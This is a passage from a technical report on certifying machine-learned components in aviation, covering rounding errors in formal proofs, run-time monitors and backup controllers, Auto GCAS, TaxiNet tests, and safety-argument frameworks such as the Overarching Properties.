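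Like Goodloe, Cofer would leave perception until later and start with simpler networks, whose inputs are a few well-defined measurements. He thinks engineers could justify using these networks even at level A, and that formal proof is one way to show they have no unintended behaviour. He does not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet the same objectives yet.

### Rounding errors

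Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, although the answer would be 1 if the computer did the subtraction first. Rounding errors in a real network are usually far smaller, but they also depend on the order of the calculations, which can differ between the computer used for the proof and the one on the aircraft.

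Rounding errors matter most when two advisories have almost equal scores. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the best score, so a tiny error could turn a weak left into a weak right. Engineers can allow for this by proving that the gap between the best score and the next best is larger than the largest possible rounding error. But this property is harder to prove, and it will not hold wherever the top two scores are nearly the same.

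Solvers make rounding errors too. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error at regular intervals and recalculates if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee that they are correct. As future work, they suggested having a separate program check each proof, which an engineer would want for a level A system.

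A proof about the trained network also does not necessarily hold for the version that will fly, because engineers may have removed connections or stored the weights with fewer digits. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps.

Bak and Tran's approach avoids part of this problem. If a system rounds its inputs to a limited set of values, engineers can run the finished network on every possible input, using the same hardware and software as the aircraft. The results then include any rounding errors, and the size of the network hardly matters. This is practical for the five numbers that each ACAS Xu network receives, but not for camera images. Even if every pixel were either black or white, an image of 8 by 16 pixels would have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible versions.

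## Monitors and backup controllers

Neither testing nor proof can yet show that a network processing camera images is safe enough for critical use. Designers who use run-time assurance assume that the network will sometimes be wrong, and rely largely on showing that a monitor and a simpler, trusted backup controller will keep the aircraft safe.

### How control passes to the backup

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, set out NASA's preliminary recommendations on the method for regulators and standards bodies. Their scheme, which engineers also call a simplex architecture, works as follows:

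1. An input check confirms that the sensor data going to the monitor and the backup are valid.
2. The untrusted controller calculates a command.
3. The monitor checks whether a stated safety limit still holds.
4. If it does, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch disconnects the untrusted controller and selects the backup.
5. The backup keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps with reduced performance.

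*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four places to put a monitor. For the runway network, a monitor on the input could detect images unlike the training data. One inside the network could detect patterns of neuron activity associated with poor performance. One on the output could reject a result if the runway appears to jump 50 metres between successive images. A fourth could monitor the aircraft instead of the network, checking whether the aircraft is straying from a safe approach path.

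### The states from which the backup can recover

Switching to the backup helps only if the backup can still prevent the accident. The recoverable set contains every state (a combination of position, speed and other variables) from which the backup can bring the aircraft to safety and keep it there. An aircraft that has not yet hit anything can already be outside this set.

Consider an aircraft diving towards flat ground at height h, with a rate of descent v. If the backup can pull up with a constant upward acceleration a, the aircraft loses a height of v²/(2a) before it stops descending. The state is therefore recoverable if:

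h > v²/(2a)

An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second, with an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared (about four times gravity), loses 100²/80 = 125 metres before it stops descending. At a height of 110 metres, the backup can no longer prevent a crash.

The monitor also has to allow for what the untrusted controller might do before the next check. Suppose the monitor checks every half second, and in that time the controller could steepen the dive to 110 metres per second. The aircraft would lose about 53 metres during the half second and another 151 metres during the recovery. The monitor must therefore switch controllers at about 204 metres. Sensor errors and slow actuators would raise this height.

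The general rule is that the untrusted controller may stay in command only if every state it could reach before the next check is in the recoverable set. Brat and Pai recommend that engineers verify the backup from any viable state in which it might take over, and that the operating conditions assumed in the design match the real ones.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set before flight, but the computation grows quickly with the number of variables describing the aircraft. Instead, a computer can predict during flight what the backup would do from the current state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. For example, the backup can supply a complete escape plan, and the switch can accept an untrusted command only if a checked plan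 will still be available afterwards. If the next plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed.

One case study applied the method to groups of F-16 fighters controlled by neural networks. The method provably prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers using the method no longer have to prove anything about the backup controller in advance, but they have to trust the checking program and its model of how the aircraft moves.

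### How reliable the monitor and backup must be

Suppose the untrusted controller gives one unsafe command per 1,000 flight hours. The monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these commands, and the backup fails in 1 of every 10,000 takeovers. A hazard occurs if the monitor misses the command, or if it catches the command and the backup then fails. With u for the rate of unsafe commands, m for the monitor's miss probability and b for the backup's failure probability, the hazard rate is:

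u × (m + (1 − m)b) ≈ 0.001 × (0.001 + 0.0001) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 1.1 per million flight hours, which is within the limit for major failures but 11 times the limit for hazardous ones. The table shows the effect that changes would have.

| Unsafe commands | Monitor misses | Backup fails | Hazards per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 |
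| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | Never | 1,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 |

Even a perfect backup would hardly improve the first result, because most of the hazards come from the monitor. To get below one hazard per billion hours without improving the network, engineers need a monitor and backup that together fail less than once in a million demands.

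The calculation also assumes that whatever causes the network's unsafe commands does not make the monitor or the backup more likely to fail. Suppose low sun causes 1 in 100 of the unsafe commands and also blinds the monitor. The monitor's miss rate then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the hazard rate rises tenfold, to about 11 per million hours. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that conditions that make the main system fail should not disable the monitor or the backup.

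Engineers cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million demands through ordinary flying, because the 3/p rule requires 3 million demands without a failure. At one demand per 1,000 flight hours, that would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. Run-time assurance still helps because engineers can create demands artificially, by feeding unsafe commands to the monitor in a simulator, and can build the monitor and backup from conventional software that is simple enough to analyse or prove correct.

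In a certification project, engineers would normally develop that software to an assurance level instead of measuring its failure rate. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examine what this means for a function that needs level A, with the monitor, switch and backup all at that level. Current processes then set three conditions:

- The network itself must meet at least level C.
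- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

Fenn and colleagues think isolating the monitor from the network could satisfy the last condition, but they find it unclear whether a learned component can satisfy the other two. Designers may also take credit for such an arrangement only once, so a developer who reached level C by pairing two level D networks, as the runway-sign project proposed, might be unable to claim level A by putting that pair behind a monitor.

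Software usually cleans up and rescales images before the network receives them. If the monitor uses the same processed images, that software must also meet the monitor's assurance level.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-established example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters. It monitors the aircraft's path and warns the pilot of an imminent impact. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The pilot is treated as the untrusted controller because pilots can, for instance, faint under high acceleration or become disoriented.

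*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA jointly developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Crashes in which pilots flew undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air Force Magazine. In the first rescue, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing dive a fraction of a second before impact. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes how it later saved a trainee who had lost consciousness.

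The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. These counts probably date from different times. The laboratory moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019, and the Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

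The rescues are strong evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service. They don't establish a failure rate, because that also requires knowing how many times the system was needed and failed. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. If that figure were the chance of success each time the system was needed, it would fail one time in 50. That would be much better than no protection, but far from the one in a million in the calculation above.

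Nuisance activations, in which the system takes over unnecessarily, also need to be measured, because a count of aircraft saved does not include them. Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's fighter units, states as a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. A fighter pilot may fly low on purpose, and an unexpected pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Waiting until the last moment to activate reduces nuisance activations but leaves less room for errors in the predicted path.

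Auto GCAS also performs a simpler task than a monitor for the runway network would. The ground is fixed, so engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always a good response. The system's record therefore supports using monitors where the danger is easy to define and a safe manoeuvre exists.

### Catching a badly trained TaxiNet

Engineers led by Collins Aerospace tried run-time assurance on TaxiNet, Boeing's centreline-following network, in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. They wanted to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a study of a similar taxiing task, sets the maximum distance from the centreline at 2 metres.

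Cofer describes three monitors that estimate this distance without using the network:

- The satellite monitor adds up velocity measurements from GPS and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional image processing. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and can also correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good position, if the other two are unavailable.

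A selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A second program predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The engineers generated both programs automatically from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. The result helps determine when the network can resume normal taxiing.

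The slow command is useful because stopping distance increases with the square of the speed. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline but heading 5 degrees away from it, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, it stops after 25 metres and ends up 2.2 metres off the line, beyond the limit. From 5 metres per second, it stops after about 6 metres and ends up 0.5 metres off. Slowing down therefore enlarges the recoverable set, and it also gives the network time to correct its estimate.

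To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The experiment showed that conventional software could catch a network's serious mistakes without analysing the network. But the engineers had chosen the defects, and a change in lighting affects a camera but not GPS. A harder test would have disrupted both the network and the monitors at once, for example with a wet runway that reflected the light and lengthened the stopping distance. A few demonstrations also cannot show whether the monitors miss one dangerous error in 1,000 or one in 10.

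### From Air Force research to an industry standard

The Air Force Research Laboratory published a study of run-time assurance for complex systems in 2013. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International issued F3269, a standard for using the method in unmanned aircraft, and in 2021 it revised the standard to cover aircraft systems more generally. According to Cofer, the aim was for the FAA to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. This would partly meet the FAA advisers' request for guidance on updating certified models.

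NASA's recommendations are stricter on one point than the 2021 standard, which promotes the method for untrusted functions that have not gone through conventional development assurance. Brat and Pai hold that a network must still be assured when it has a monitor, because the two may interact in unexpected ways. Under the standard, designers should not use monitors to make up for a poor design. NASA had also commissioned *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study of a more radical approach.

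NASA has since tested the method in flight on small unmanned aircraft for urban use. Ancel (2024) describes an architecture in which the run-time assurance software operates independently of an unassured autopilot and assesses risk in real time. The software can start a contingency response automatically, or a pilot can intervene.

The Air Force laboratory and its partners have also built a system that avoids collisions between aircraft and combined it with Auto GCAS. Combining them matters because two backups that are each safe on their own can conflict. For example, a climb away from the ground could put a fighter in the path of another aircraft. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitors in a layered scheme be consistent with one another.

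### The FAA's three questions

The FAA listed run-time assurance among its research needs in 2024 and set three questions for researchers, which amount to the following:

- Did the engineers correctly design the model that the monitor uses to judge safety?
- If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why is it not the primary system?
- How much confidence is needed to accept that guarantee?

The evidence for the monitor's model is good only where engineers understand the physics. The TaxiNet team could prove that its software followed the specification, but not that the specification had the right braking distance for every runway surface. If ice cut the braking in the example above to a quarter, the aircraft would need 100 metres to stop instead of 25, and software that followed the specification perfectly would stop it too late. Brat and Pai propose that domain experts validate the requirements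 behind the monitor, and that the aircraft's safety analysis include the monitor's own possible failures. The FAA planned to evaluate by the end of 2025 whether a digital twin, a computer model that runs in parallel with the real system, could monitor AI in operation.

A backup controller can be safer than the primary system in an emergency, but it usually cannot replace that system because it does only part of the job. TaxiNet's backup stops the aircraft, so it could not get the aircraft to the runway. Auto GCAS can pull a fighter out of a dive but cannot fly a mission.

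This answer is weaker when the backup can do the whole job. In a later Collins demonstration, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around another aircraft. The run-time assurance software predicted where both routes would lead, assessed whether the aircraft would stay well clear, and selected one. Cofer reports that the team also tested the software with an intentionally defective network. The conventional planner in such a design could handle every encounter, so the applicant would have to show that the network brings some benefit, such as shorter detours, that justifies the extra complexity and the risk of an undetected error.

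The confidence needed in the backup depends on how often it has to take over and how bad a failure would be. For a catastrophic failure condition and one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, the earlier calculation gives a limit of one failure in a million demands for the monitor and backup together. None of the demonstrations included nearly enough testing to show this. A proof can cover every state in a model, as in the work by Mehmood and colleagues, but someone still has to show that the model matches the aircraft.

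*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the report from the FAA's 2021 to 2024 contract study, found that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in learned models and that safety-critical use requires significant advances in certification. It recommended more research on real-time monitoring and on how people interact with AI. The report, which the FAA had by June 2026, treated monitors as one promising technique but not as a finished means of compliance.

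### When no safe backup exists

One of the main questions AVSI (2020) named for its machine-learning project was whether monitors could work for every application, and when they could not. One limit is the lack of a safe alternative in some situations, such as in flight, when an aircraft can't stop as it could while taxiing.

For the runway network, the obvious backup is a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. This is safe if the aircraft has enough power and fuel and somewhere else to land. If it has fuel for 20 minutes and the nearest airport without fog is 40 minutes away, it still cannot land safely after climbing. The recoverable set therefore has to account for fuel and alternative airports as well as height and speed. The last chance to switch may then come long before the approach, while the aircraft can still reach a clear airport, which is too early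 for the monitor to detect whether the network will misread the runway.

Fenn and colleagues point out that how good a backup needs to be depends on how often and for how long it has to operate. A basic controller may be adequate for a one-minute climb but not for an hour's flight in bad weather. A better backup costs more to assure, and at some point it becomes as complex as the system it protects.

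### When the monitor has to interpret images

A monitor can detect the risk of a collision with the ground by comparing measured positions with a map. But it may have to interpret the same view as the runway network to check whether that network has located the right runway. If engineers use a second network for this, they have to assure that network too. Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for detecting unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned.

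Such monitors can also miss errors on inputs that look familiar, because engineers cannot easily specify a monitor for failures they did not anticipate. Researchers in the NASA University Leadership Initiative are developing software that detects when a learned component is uncertain and transfers control to trusted software. The network's own uncertainty estimates would be a poor basis for this, at least in Daedalean's project, where they were much too low on runways outside the training data.

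A separate sensor avoids some of these problems. For example, a light sensor could disable a network after dark if it was trained only in daylight. But engineers must know in advance which conditions cause poor performance. Fenn and colleagues also cite the objection that the main system will have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor, and so will usually perceive its surroundings better.

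Satellite navigation and a runway database could check the runway network's position estimate accurately. But an aircraft with reliable satellite navigation has less need of the network, and losing the signal would also disable the monitor. The TaxiNet team had two substitutes for GPS, a vision monitor and an inertial monitor. The vision monitor could suffer from the same glare as the network. The inertial monitor drifts, because a constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at² after time t. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, grows in 20 seconds to 2 metres, which is the whole permitted distance from the centreline.

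### When switching is itself dangerous

Emergencies are rare, so even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3.6 million checks in 1,000 hours. If one check per million raises a false alarm, the monitor triggers an average of 3.6 needless takeovers in that time. If it also catches one unsafe command in those 1,000 hours, nearly four out of five takeovers are unnecessary.

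This may be acceptable if a takeover only slows the aircraft, but a needless halt could leave it on the runway in front of a landing aircraft. If one needless takeover in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, false alarms would cause 360 catastrophes per billion hours, even if the monitor caught every real error. The reliability calculation has to include this risk, and making the monitor more sensitive would usually increase it by producing more false alarms.

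Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may have to give false warnings more often. They also recommend stable switching, because control could otherwise pass rapidly back and forth when the aircraft is close to the limit. Designers can prevent this by requiring a wider safety margin for returning control to the network than for taking it away. The backup then flies the aircraft for longer, which is another reason why a very basic backup may not be good enough.

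These trade-offs make the switching rule difficult to write by hand. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus (2020) trained a program to decide when to switch and reports that it consistently outperformed a rule designed by engineers. But this puts a learned component in the part of the system that has to be trustworthy. Fenn and colleagues think a learned switch might be formally verifiable if engineers can specify its decisions precisely, as they can for a collision-avoidance network with a few measured inputs.

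## Safety arguments in place of process checklists

Tests, proofs and monitors each provide part of the evidence for a machine-learned component, and someone has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough. For conventional software, DO-178C largely settles this with a list of objectives for each design assurance level, but a neural network meets some of these objectives too easily and cannot meet others.

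At an FAA technical meeting, NASA researcher Neogi (2024) asked in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* what evidence would be sufficient to show that an AI component meets its requirements. Neogi warned that without an accepted way to assure such components, development costs too much, adoption slows and the risks remain unknown.

The FAA and NASA have explored replacing the list of objectives with a few properties that every product must have. The applicant decides how to show them and sets out the reasoning in an assurance case. This starts with a claim, for example that the runway network is accurate enough for daylight approaches. Under the claim are premises:

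- The test images represent daylight approaches.
- The network stayed within its error limit on those images.
- The version on the aircraft gives the same answers as the version the engineers tested.

Each premise needs its own evidence, such as a review of the images or a test report. A developer writing an assurance case has to show that the work was done, as with a checklist, and also explain why that work supports the claim.

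### Assurance with fewer pilots

NASA had already funded research on safety arguments. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018), Alves, Bhatt and colleagues from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International studied what would change if an automated system took over work from one of an aircraft's two pilots.

Current assurance relies on people as the last safeguard. An autopilot that cannot handle a situation can disconnect and leave the pilots to fly. A system that replaces one of those pilots has to resolve more problems without handing them over. Its data on the state of the aircraft may also differ from what the remaining pilot believes, and the difference may go undetected.

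Alves and colleagues derived requirements for such a system from crew resource management, the practices by which two pilots share tasks and check each other's work. The requirements covered monitoring instruments, talking to air traffic control and working through checklists. The team proposed an assurance case to combine evidence from simulation and from model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states. Different functions could then receive different degrees of assurance.

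Alves and colleagues also warned that a machine-learning module may behave in unintended ways if its developers specify its objective wrongly or its environment changes. They set out to identify gaps and questions, not to recommend a particular architecture or verification technique. They gave reasons for using assurance cases but did not test whether the cases lead to better decisions.

### The three Overarching Properties

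NASA's Michael Holloway set out the Overarching Properties in 2019. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, the first report from General Electric's (GE) study for the FAA, give his definitions:

- **Intent:** The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** The implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
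- **Innocuity:** Any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is what stakeholders need from the product. The defined intended behaviour is the written version of this, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware or software that needs approval. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions. An impact is unacceptable if it can directly or indirectly harm the aircraft or its components.

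A product needs all three properties. They do not depend on any particular technology, so an applicant could also use them for commercial software not developed to aviation standards.

Requiring the runway network to output the positions of a runway's four corners would not be enough to establish intent, because the pilot also needs them to be the corners of the correct runway. At an airport with parallel runways, the network could satisfy the requirement perfectly and still guide the aircraft to the wrong one.

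Correctness concerns only whether the network meets its written requirement. Engineers can measure the network's errors on test images, but they must also show that those images represent the foreseeable conditions, including snow, glare and worn paint.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In conventional software, engineers can find code that no requirement mentions, such as a leftover diagnostic routine, and either delete it or show that it is harmless. Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway, which no requirement called for either. Engineers cannot find and delete the weights responsible, because the network probably uses the same weights to recognise real runways. Since they cannot separate the required parts of the network from the rest, they cannot check the rest for harmful effects.

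### GE's argument for a level D battery monitor

GE's first example was a backup power supply that keeps an aircraft's flight data recorder running for ten minutes after the main power fails. The design included two small neural networks. One estimated how much charge the battery held, and the system recharged the battery when the charge was 30% or less. The other estimated how far the battery had deteriorated, and the system called for a replacement when its capacity fell below 70% of the original. Losing the backup power would be a minor failure, so the system needed only level D.

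The team split the three properties into 11 premises and proposed evidence for each that would be suitable at level D.

| Premise | Proposed evidence at level D |
|---|---|
| **Intent** | |
| A1. The requirements cover every relevant need | A reviewer checks the requirements |
| A2. Engineers can verify the requirements | A reviewer checks the test plan |
| A3. The development data contain no malicious or wrong examples | None needed |
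| A4. The design deals with abnormal inputs | A reviewer checks the design |
| **Correctness** | |
| B1. Developers trained the network on the intended data | None needed |
| B2. The qualification data represent the operating conditions | A reviewer checks the data |
| B3 and B4. The network and its software meet the requirements | Test results |
| B5. The software handles abnormal inputs correctly | Robustness test results |
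| **Innocuity** | |
| C1. The safety assessment identifies every dangerous failure mode | A reviewer checks the assessment |
| C2. The requirements mitigate every identified failure mode | A reviewer checks the requirements |

Six of the nine premises that need evidence depend on a reviewer's judgement, and three depend on tests. The team dropped A3 and B1 because the training data play roughly the role of low-level requirements, which DO-178C does not require developers to review at level D. This makes the argument easier to relate to current practice, but the old checklist still determines how much evidence is enough. Paul and colleagues say they would like to remove this dependence.

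With premises C1 and C2, engineers don't have to identify the unnecessary parts of a network. Let F be the set of all dangerous failure modes, I the set the engineers have identified, and M the set they have mitigated. Under C1, F lies entirely within I, and under C2, I lies entirely within M. F therefore lies within M, so if the software meets its requirements, no dangerous failure mode remains. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the engineers having identified every dangerous failure mode. The team called this an "ad-hoc solution" for use until someone finds a way to identify the parts of a network.

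Looking for failure modes led the engineers to add requirements for the monitor to report a failure if the voltage, current or temperature was outside its stated range, so that the networks would not have to give estimates for such inputs.

A reviewer would have much to decide about the available data, which came from a NASA laboratory test of four batteries. GE trained the deterioration network on three of them and checked it on the fourth, and trained the charge network on one and checked it on the other three. The requirements covered temperatures from −15 to 55 °C. Paul and colleagues state in one place that the batteries ran at room temperature and in another that they ran at different temperatures. A reviewer would have to resolve this discrepancy before accepting premise B2, and then decide whether four batteries could represent every battery in service.

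The team generated code from the networks and ran preliminary tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. They also drew the argument as a diagram and marked the goals that still had no evidence. They planned to store the requirements, hazards and test results in a database that could eventually assemble such diagrams automatically. The database would help reviewers trace each hazard to a requirement, but it could not show whether a hazard was missing.

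### A runway system at level A

GE's 2026 study applied a revised version of the argument to the runway alignment system, which steers the aircraft onto the centreline while it slows to a stop after touchdown. One possible use is landing an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated.

Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, a filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The team assumed level A for two versions of the system, one with a human who could override the autopilot and one without.

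Paul and colleagues modelled the hypothetical system's architecture in design software and used an existing open-source network, but they report no aircraft hardware or flight test. The images came from a flight simulator and showed one runway from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna. The team does not describe networks for the other two cameras, which would see the runway from different positions.

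Before an image reaches the network, software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and converts the rest to a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels. It then divides the image into 128 blocks and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each, so the network receives only 128 numbers. This should preserve painted lines, which are brighter than the runway surface, but patches of snow or reflections from water could be just as bright.

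The network's developers trained four versions on images taken in different lighting and a fifth on all the images. The table gives each version's error on test images, as the sum of the mean squared errors in position and heading.

| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
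| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The GE team chose the version trained on all four conditions. Its error at night is four to six times its error in the other conditions. If the night figure of 15.7 came entirely from sideways position, measured in metres, the typical error would be √15.7, or about 4 metres. But the figure is an average that combines position and heading, so it does not show how often the network makes a dangerous error. The tests also did not include rain, snow or a second runway.

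### How the hazards lead to the premises

The safety assessment traces hazards from the aircraft down to the network. The two catastrophic failures at the top level are losing the steering and steering wrongly. The perception units could cause these failures by giving no data or misleading data.

The team then listed two ways a network could contribute to a failure. Its answer could be wrong because noise, tilt or stretching had altered the image in ways the training data did not cover. Or a change such as recalibrating the camera could make the images so unfamiliar that the filter rejected them, leaving the network with no input. Rejecting images prevents wrong answers, but losing all the data is also catastrophic on this system. If maintenance staff installed the same faulty update on all three cameras, the filters could work as designed and still leave the aircraft without guidance.

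Paul and colleagues counted any network behaviour that could lead to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even if the network was working as expected. Engineers expect a network to get some ordinary but unfamiliar images wrong, so they might not otherwise call those errors failures.

This required a change to the innocuity argument. A perception unit has no independent information that would reveal such an error, so requirements on the unit alone cannot mitigate it. The revised premise C2 therefore also covers requirements on other parts of the aircraft. The table shows what an applicant would have to establish and how far the runway study goes toward establishing it.

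| Property | What the applicant must show | What the study provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, the development data suit the operating conditions, and the network stays within its intended use | Example requirements and about 179,000 simulated training images | How to define an abnormal image and check that the data are representative |
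| Correctness | Developers used a suitable training process and qualification data, and both the network and its installed version meet the requirements | Average errors on about 26,000 simulated test images | Separate qualification data, and results from the aircraft's computer |
| Innocuity | Engineers have identified every failure condition, and requirements on the network or other components mitigate each one | A partial list of failure conditions and two example safeguards | Whether the list is complete and the safeguards work |

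The examples would not yet satisfy the premises. The listed runway requirements specify that the network must calculate the angle between the aircraft and the centreline, but they set no limit on the error, so a network that was always 20 degrees out could arguably satisfy them. They also omit sideways position. The battery monitor's requirements were more precise, with a tolerance of 1% on the point at which the battery needed replacing.

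One safeguard requires the training data to include every known variation, other than a deliberate attack, that can affect the network's output. The team says judging the quality of this requirement was outside the study's scope. The requirement is hard to verify because nobody has a complete list of such variations, and training on a variation does not guarantee the right answer.

The other safeguard requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three perception units disagree for ten consecutive cycles, but it does not specify how long a cycle lasts. An aircraft moving at 50 metres per second and heading 2 degrees away from the centreline would drift sideways by about 1.7 metres every second. It would drift about 17 metres before the announcement if the system ran one cycle per second, the rate at which the simulator recorded its images, and about 1.7 metres if it ran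 ten.

There would be no announcement if glare led two of the units to agree on the same wrong position. In the version without a human, an announcement alone would not keep the aircraft on the runway. Paul and colleagues offer the three units only as a simple illustration, and a real design would need to specify what happens after an announcement.

### What the level A argument assumes

The argument covers only the filter and the network. The GE team followed the principle that existing standards should apply wherever they work, so it assumed that engineers would assure the rest of the system by conventional methods or with separate arguments. The rest of the system includes the software that reduces each image to 128 numbers. That software must process images identically during development, qualification and flight, or the test results may not apply to the aircraft.

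The argument also does not cover the safeguards in the flight management system. To show innocuity, the applicant must establish that the system has adequate requirements, and a separate verification must show that it meets them. Approving the network's argument alone would not establish that the aircraft was safe.

The premises specify what an applicant must show but not how to show it. The team had suggested specific evidence for the battery monitor at level D, but it left engineers to write a plan suited to level A for the runway system. It still required the development and qualification teams to use separate data, so that neither could adapt the network or the tests to data it should not have seen.

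Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their list of failure conditions is incomplete, and that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition of such a system. Premise C1 therefore lacks adequate support in this example, and the innocuity argument fails without it. Their open questions also include how to estimate a network's failure probability and how to detect its failures in operation.

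The team claims that the approach is promising and provides a foundation for further work, but does not claim to have shown that the runway system is safe. The study's main practical result is that a level A example exposed gaps in the level D argument, particularly the need for safeguards outside the network.

### A checklist and an argument for the same system

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), a study by researchers at the University of Stuttgart, allows a comparison between the Overarching Properties and a process checklist. It applied both the properties and EASA's draft objectives to a system that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's electronics. The study was separate from GE's, although Daw had previously published work on the properties with NASA researchers.

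The system measures how a device's voltage changes with current, and uses the resulting curve to recognise four colours of LED lamp. It could control cabin lighting at level D or emergency lighting at level A. A classifier network identifies the colour. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the curve and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the device is unlike those in the training data.

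The researchers measured 20 lamps of each colour 20 times, which gave 1,600 curves. The classifier labelled all of them correctly. But it gave a wrong answer for every motor and empty socket, mostly with 100% confidence, so it could not safely work alone. The autoencoder caught these cases. The team also ran the complete system on avionics hardware with seven lamps, and it passed all the tests.

A further test revealed that the classifier had misidentified a lamp. It was a different type of green lamp, accidentally included in the temperature measurements, and its curve resembled that of a blue lamp. The autoencoder raised no alarm because the curve looked normal.

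The project left 13 of EASA's objectives unmet. Seven of these did not apply at level D, and others required formal plans or independent checks that a small research team could not provide. A company with more staff could meet many of them by doing more work.

The Overarching Properties led the researchers to a different kind of weakness. They looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in an argument, and found several that they could not remove:

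- They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete, or that the data represented those conditions.
- They did not know which of the network's parameters a reviewer should examine, or which analyses would be sufficient.
- They had no established method for identifying every unsuitable device that someone might plug in.
- They had no measure of how much test data was enough.
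- They could not be sure that they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

The last of these is the same weakness as in GE's premise C1. A second team found it in a much simpler system, whose inputs were short voltage curves, so the problem is not limited to images. Luettig and colleagues found writing the argument useful mainly because it showed where evidence was lacking.

### Objections to safety arguments

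GE's reports define an argument as an attempt to convince others of a claim by reasoning. Such an attempt can succeed even if the reasoning is unsound or the claim is false. For example, a diagram that links every identified hazard to a safeguard looks complete even when it omits a hazard that nobody thought of.

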